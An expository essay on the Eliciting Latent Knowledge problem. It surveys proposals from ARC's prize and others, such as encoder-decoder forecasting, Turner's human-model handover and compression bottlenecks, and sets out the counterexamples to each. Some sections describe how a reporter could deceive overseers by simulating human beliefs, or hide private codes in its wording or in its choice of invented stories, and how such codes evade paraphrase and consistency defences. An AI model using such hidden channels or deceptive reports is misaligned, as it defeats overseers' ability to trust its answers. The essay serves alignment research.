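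The impossibility in the title depends on the assumption that the training method doesn't favour any one system over others that do equally well on the training examples. The conclusion then follows almost at once, because the honest system and the simulator do equally well on those examples. Actual training does favour some solutions, since the learning algorithm and penalties such as those for complexity make them easier to reach. The theorem therefore shows only that correct feedback alone can't guarantee an honest system, and leaves open whether one is likely.

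Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its questioners divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the problem of translating between different concepts, which Christiano and colleagues regard as crucial. The theorem would be less worrying if dishonesty made a reporter do worse in some other part of its training, and the encoder-decoder proposals try to ensure that it does.

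### Making prediction depend on the answers

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, some entrants noticed that a human simulator must give the same answers about any two worlds that look the same on video, while a direct translator's answers would differ if the diamond were missing in one of them. Perhaps training could reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state.

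This fails because a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. The reporter's answers would vary a lot without being more honest.

A better test is whether the answers are useful. In the largest family of prize-winning entries, the reporter earns a reward when an auxiliary model succeeds at some task using its answers. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which now exist, have an objective close to this, so the objections to this family apply to them.

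Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar chose forecasting the video itself as the task. An encoder sees the available observations and answers questions about the scene. A decoder has to predict the rest of the video, and it can learn about the scene only by asking the encoder questions. Reinforcement learning teaches the decoder which questions to ask. The encoder also trains on questions that people have answered, which should keep its language close to the way people speak.

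Suppose a thief has taped a picture of the room over the camera, and the tape is about to give way. The decoder queries the encoder about whether anything is blocking the view. If the encoder is a direct translator, it reports that a picture is in the way and the tape is coming loose, so the decoder can predict that the picture will fall. If the encoder is a human simulator, it reports that the view is clear, because the room looks normal on camera. The decoder then wrongly predicts that nothing will change.

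Honest answers should therefore earn a better prediction score, as long as the training data includes scenes that take more than human understanding to predict. Nobody has to label those scenes, because the rest of the video shows which answers were useful. However, the feedback only covers facts that affect the video. If the tape holds and the theft never leaves a trace, an honest answer and a false one may lead to equally good forecasts. The proposal depends on the encoder learning to translate in scenes where this improves the forecast, and still translating in scenes where it makes no difference.

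### The cost of human concepts

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar assume that direct translation loses nothing. Let $X$ be the encoder's internal model of the scene, $Z$ its answers and $Y$ the rest of the video. For prediction, the assumption amounts to

$$I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y),$$

which is strict sufficiency in the sense of the information bottleneck.

The argument for honesty only requires honest answers to be more informative than a human simulator's, even if they omit some of what the decoder needs. Suppose that the encoder's internal model contains 10 bits of information about the rest of the video, honest answers convey 7 of them, and a human simulator conveys 4. A prediction objective still favours the direct translator over the human simulator, but the decoder lacks 3 bits that an ordinary predictor would have used.

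Those bits might concern a pattern in the vault's electronics that determines when the lights flicker. If people have no concept for the pattern, none of the decoder's questions can cover it, and its forecasts of the flicker get worse. Under the rules of the game, a large enough loss of accuracy disqualifies the method even if all of its answers are honest. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar reply that the loss may be small if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, is enough to predict well. Their reply seems more plausible for predicting the main events in a video than for predicting its exact pixels.

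The lost bits also create an incentive to use a private code. An encoder that conveys 7 bits honestly and encodes the other 3 in its choice of words lets the decoder predict better than an honest encoder could. So would an encoder that conveyed all 10 bits in code and gave false descriptions, as long as it still matched the human labels on the easy scenes. A private code improves prediction more when the encoder's concepts are further from human ones.

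### Turner's alternative

Alex Turner proposed a design that avoids this loss of information. The predictor spends part of its time thinking in its own way, hands the problem to a model of a human, and then takes it back. If the whole process takes $n$ steps and the human model gets a share $p$ of them, the three stages last

$$\frac{(1-p)\,n}{2}, \qquad p\,n, \qquad \frac{(1-p)\,n}{2}$$

steps. With $p = 1/3$, each stage gets a third of the time. At the first handover, an encoder turns the predictor's state into beliefs for the human model. At the second, a decoder turns the human model's conclusions into something the predictor can use. Training adjusts everything except the human model.

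Unlike in the design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, the predictor keeps its own state while the human model runs. It can combine the human model's conclusions with that state or ignore them. At worst, it loses the time that the human model used. After training, the developers could set $p$ to zero, let the predictor do all the reasoning, and use the encoder only to fill in the human model's beliefs before asking it questions.

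Turner's argument for honesty is also different. A person can help solve a problem only if they know something about it. If the encoder gives the human model only the beliefs that a person would have reached from the video, the human model adds nothing that the predictor hasn't already computed. Accurate beliefs would let the human model contribute something new.

The encoder might still give accurate beliefs while the human model is working and switch to simulated human beliefs when the questions begin. To prevent this, Turner proposes randomly varying the time of the handover and the human's share, so that the encoder can't predict which use is coming.

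Even with these measures, inaccurate beliefs can still be helpful. The Alignment Research Center describes an encoder that invents a scene containing a computer whose output will decide what happens next. The human model then works out that output. If the predictor needs the result of that calculation, the human model has been very useful, although its beliefs have almost nothing to do with the vault.

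Evan Hubinger suggested to Turner another way the ​design could fail, in which the encoder gives the human model views from several imaginary extra cameras. These views are accurate during training, so the human model reasons well and answers the questions correctly. A more advanced theft might fool the imaginary cameras as well as the real one, and the human model would then believe that the diamond was safe. Turner accepted this as a definite counterexample and thought it about 90% likely that every simple design has one.

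The answers-only design was attractive because its decoder depends entirely on the answers, which creates an incentive to make them informative. Keeping the predictor's state intact weakens that incentive, because the predictor then needs only some useful work from the human model, and the human model can do that work even with false beliefs.

### Messages in the wording

The Alignment Research Center objects that an answers-only design may reward codes more than honesty. A code is easiest to hide in the phrasing. "The diamond is still there" and "The diamond remains there" mean the same to a person, so the choice between them can give the decoder one bit of information about something else. A longer answer with ten such choices can provide ten bits, while an honest answer to a yes/no question provides at most one.

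Questions that people can't answer offer another channel. Suppose there are 20 independent facts that people have no way to check, and each is true 90% of the time. Honest answers to all 20 contain

$$20 \times H(0.9) \approx 20 \times 0.469 \approx 9.4 \text{ bits}.$$

An encoder that ignores the facts and uses each "yes" or "no" as a symbol in a code can send 20 bits. The human-labelled data doesn't prevent this, because people label only what they are confident about. If each fact were equally likely to be true or false, the code would carry no more information than honest answers, which would also contain 20 bits. But the decoder may have little use for those particular facts, and the code could carry any other information instead.

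In the organisation's view, channels like these are practically always available. An entry that had no defence against them received only an honourable mention.

Entrants suggested two main kinds of defence. One removes information from the wording, for example by having another model rewrite each answer or by accepting only "yes" and "no". The other makes the answers constrain each other. If one answer is that a picture covers the camera, another can't be that the camera has a clear view of the room. With enough connected questions, the encoder can no longer set each answer independently, which should make a code much harder to compute.

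Krakovna, Varma and Kumar proposed penalties for long or unpredictable answers, and a second network that would learn to detect questions and answers unlike those of people. The penalty for unpredictability targets the gap between 9.4 and 20 bits, because a stream of coded answers looks more random than the truth. They accept that a limit on length could make predictions worse, and that simple penalties like these don't deal with every code.

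### Messages in the facts

A more careful encoder could choose a complete story about the vault that fits the video and everything the person believes. If there are 1,024 equally plausible stories, choosing one can convey 10 bits. Rewriting the answers doesn't remove this message, because it is in their meaning. Checking the answers against each other doesn't reveal it either, because they all fit the same story.

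The Alignment Research Center uses the dark side of the moon as an extreme example. Events there have no bearing on the vault, so an encoder could invent them freely. Dropping irrelevant questions solves that, but the video can also leave facts about the vault itself open. Once a person suspects that someone has tampered with the camera, the video no longer settles where the diamond is, who has been in the room, when they left, or even whether the tampering happened. An encoder might therefore use "someone has tampered with the camera" as a symbol for some unrelated detail, which would make the answer that the diamond's owner most needs unreliable.

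The private codes in Dingeto's sandbox were similar. They were easy to use because the story slots could take any value without contradicting one another. Consistency checks are meant to remove that freedom.

Whether they remove enough of it depends on how much computation the encoder and decoder need to fit a message into a coherent story and recover it. The task is like filling in a crossword so that the finished grid also spells out a telephone number, since each entry restricts the others. It is easy when the facts in the story are only loosely connected, but may take more work than honest translation when they are tightly connected.

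The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such a code may be impractical in general. The objection counts as a counterexample only if the encoder and decoder can find and read these stories with little computation. The Center considers this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to entries that only this objection could defeat.

Another defence would be to train several encoder-decoder pairs separately and then exchange their messages. The pairs would probably settle on different codes, but "the diamond is gone" would mean the same to all of them, so a code would be much less useful. If the pairs kept training together, however, they might converge on a shared code. The exchange also would not help with facts that cannot be expressed in human terms.

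### Compressing the state until the video is gone

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer started from a different weakness of the human simulator, its need for the video. They proposed taking the video away from the reporter, as did another entrant, listed only as "P". A compressor reads the predictor's state and writes a smaller code $Z$. The reporter must answer a chosen set of questions, $S$, from that code alone.

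Training can make $Z$ as small as possible while keeping the answers correct. Alternatively, it can add a reconstructor trained to recover the video from $Z$, and penalise the compressor whenever the reconstructor succeeds. This penalty reverses the aim of a natural language autoencoder.

For the vault, $Z$ might contain the position of the diamond and the condition of the camera, but not the pattern of shadows on the wall. A person watching the video might notice an odd shadow and become suspicious. A reporter that has only $Z$ can't tell whether the shadow was there, so it would have to guess the person's reaction in order to imitate them. It can still look up the position of the diamond, so honest answers would be easy to give.

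The code can't conceal the video completely, because the answers reveal part of it. If the diamond is on the pedestal and the camera works, the video probably shows a diamond. Realistically, $Z$ should reveal nothing about the video beyond what follows from the answers to $S$. In information bottleneck terms, those answers are the target $Y$, and everything else in the predictor's state should be discarded. The INDEX bound still makes $Z$ long if $S$ contains many unrelated questions, but its length matters less here because the reporter reads $Z$ and a person reads only the answers.

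### A shorter code that copies human errors

The compressor sees the whole state, including the predicted video, so before anyone removes the video it can work out what a person would believe and write those beliefs into $Z$. The reporter then makes the same mistakes as a human simulator by reading those beliefs from $Z$, without simulating anyone.

Beliefs of this kind also allow a very short code. Suppose that $S$ contains two questions, whether the diamond is in the room and whether the camera's view is genuine. They define four possible worlds. A person who has seen many ordinary days at the vault might rate them like this:

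| World | Person's probability | Ideal code length |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the room, view genuine | 97% | 0.04 bits |
| Diamond in the room, view faked | 1% | 6.64 bits |
| Diamond gone, view genuine | 1% | 6.64 bits |
| Diamond gone, view faked | 1% | 6.64 bits |

Two plain yes/no answers take 2 bits. An ideal code gives short descriptions to expected worlds and long ones to surprising worlds, with $\log_2(1/q)$ bits for a world of probability $q$. If the worlds occur as often as the person expects, the average is

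$$0.97\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.97} + 3 \times 0.01\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 \text{ bits}.$$

No code can encode a single scene in 0.04 bits, so the compressor can reach this average only by encoding many scenes together. A thousand scenes would then take about 242 bits instead of 2,000. Encoding each scene separately takes at least one bit per scene, and the best such code averages 1.05. The combined code may not contain any bit that stands for "the diamond is in the room". It is short and sufficient, but a person couldn't read it without the reporter.

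Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake view. A compressor that translates honestly has to record the fourth world, which takes 6.64 bits. One that simulates a person records the first world, because the video looks normal, and this takes 0.04 bits. If the size penalty applies to scenes like this, it favours the false record by 6.6 bits. Both compressors write the same thing in the scenes that people can label, so the labels don't correct the error.

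The 0.24-bit average alone does not put honesty at a disadvantage, because an honest compressor could translate the state into the two answers and then use the same code, with the same average length in scenes where people are right. The Alignment Research Center compares this short code with one that keeps enough of the predictor's own state for the reporter to translate later. The second code is longer because it includes details that mean nothing to a person. Pressure to shrink $Z$ therefore moves the translation from the reporter into the compressor. The compressor still has the video, so the original choice between direct translation and human simulation arises again there.

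### Could a compressor find such a code?

Two yes/no questions give the compressor only four combinations of answers to consider, but 40 give about 1.1 trillion, and the most straightforward method would compute the person's probability for every one. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this counterexample is computationally feasible and says that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

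A compressor could simulate a person and write down a plain list of 40 answers, without any ideal code, but it might then lose to an honest compressor. Suppose a thousand questions about the vault all depend on the positions of a few objects, which the predictor stores in 50 bits. A code that keeps those 50 bits lets the reporter work out every answer, whereas a plain list takes 1,000 bits. To compete, the simulating compressor has to find and exploit the structure in the person's beliefs just as well. Both simulating the person and compressing the resulting answers therefore have to be easy.

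A compressor may not need to list all the combinations. If the questions fall into unrelated groups, for example, it can encode each group separately. The Alignment Research Center notes that approximations needing little computation exist in some settings, but treats the assumption that they are available as a further pessimistic one. It expects the best compressor in practice to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

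For an overseer, that mixture would be better than a pure human simulator but hard to rely on. The reporter might track the diamond honestly but repeat human mistakes about the camera. Both kinds of answer would look right in every scene people could check, so a good record on the diamond would give little reason to trust the answers about the camera.

### How much each counterexample settles

The objection about wording needs the fewest special assumptions and is the strongest objection to the basic answers-only design. It shows that being useful to a decoder doesn't guarantee that the answers are honest, but it doesn't rule out versions that restrict the answers and check them against each other. Training also won't necessarily lead the encoder to use wording as a channel, and paraphrase tests on released natural language autoencoders have found little sign of a code in the wording.

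Codes made from plausible stories also rule out a guarantee for the restricted versions, but only if such codes can take little computation. A proof that they always take more computation than honest translation would answer the objection. An experiment could offer weaker evidence by adding connections between facts in a system like Dingeto's and measuring whether the private codes disappear.

The counterexample to compression shows that hiding the video from the reporter does not prevent human simulation, because the simulation can happen earlier, in the compressor. Direct translation may still be the best compression a practical system can find, at least for many questions. To test this, researchers would need scenes where they know the truth but a human observer would get it wrong. They would train only on scenes the observer understands, then compare the reporter's answers on the other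 scenes with both the truth and the observer's beliefs.

A more recent design, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), combines a language bottleneck with consistency checks. The predictor must express its reasoning about hidden facts as explicit statements in ordinary language, with a probability for each. Some questions ask whether something is true, while others ask what a person would say about it. This distinction is meant to keep the direct translator's task separate from the human simulator's during training. If a statement sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities should be inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

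Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that don't act as agents, so a predictor without goals isn't automatically exempt. The consistency penalty might make training prefer honest answers, in which case the indifference condition wouldn't hold, but a sufficiently coherent false story could also avoid the penalty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the latent knowledge problem is not fully resolved, and bases its safety argument on guarantees that don't need a full solution. Its method applies only to beliefs that the predictor can put into words.
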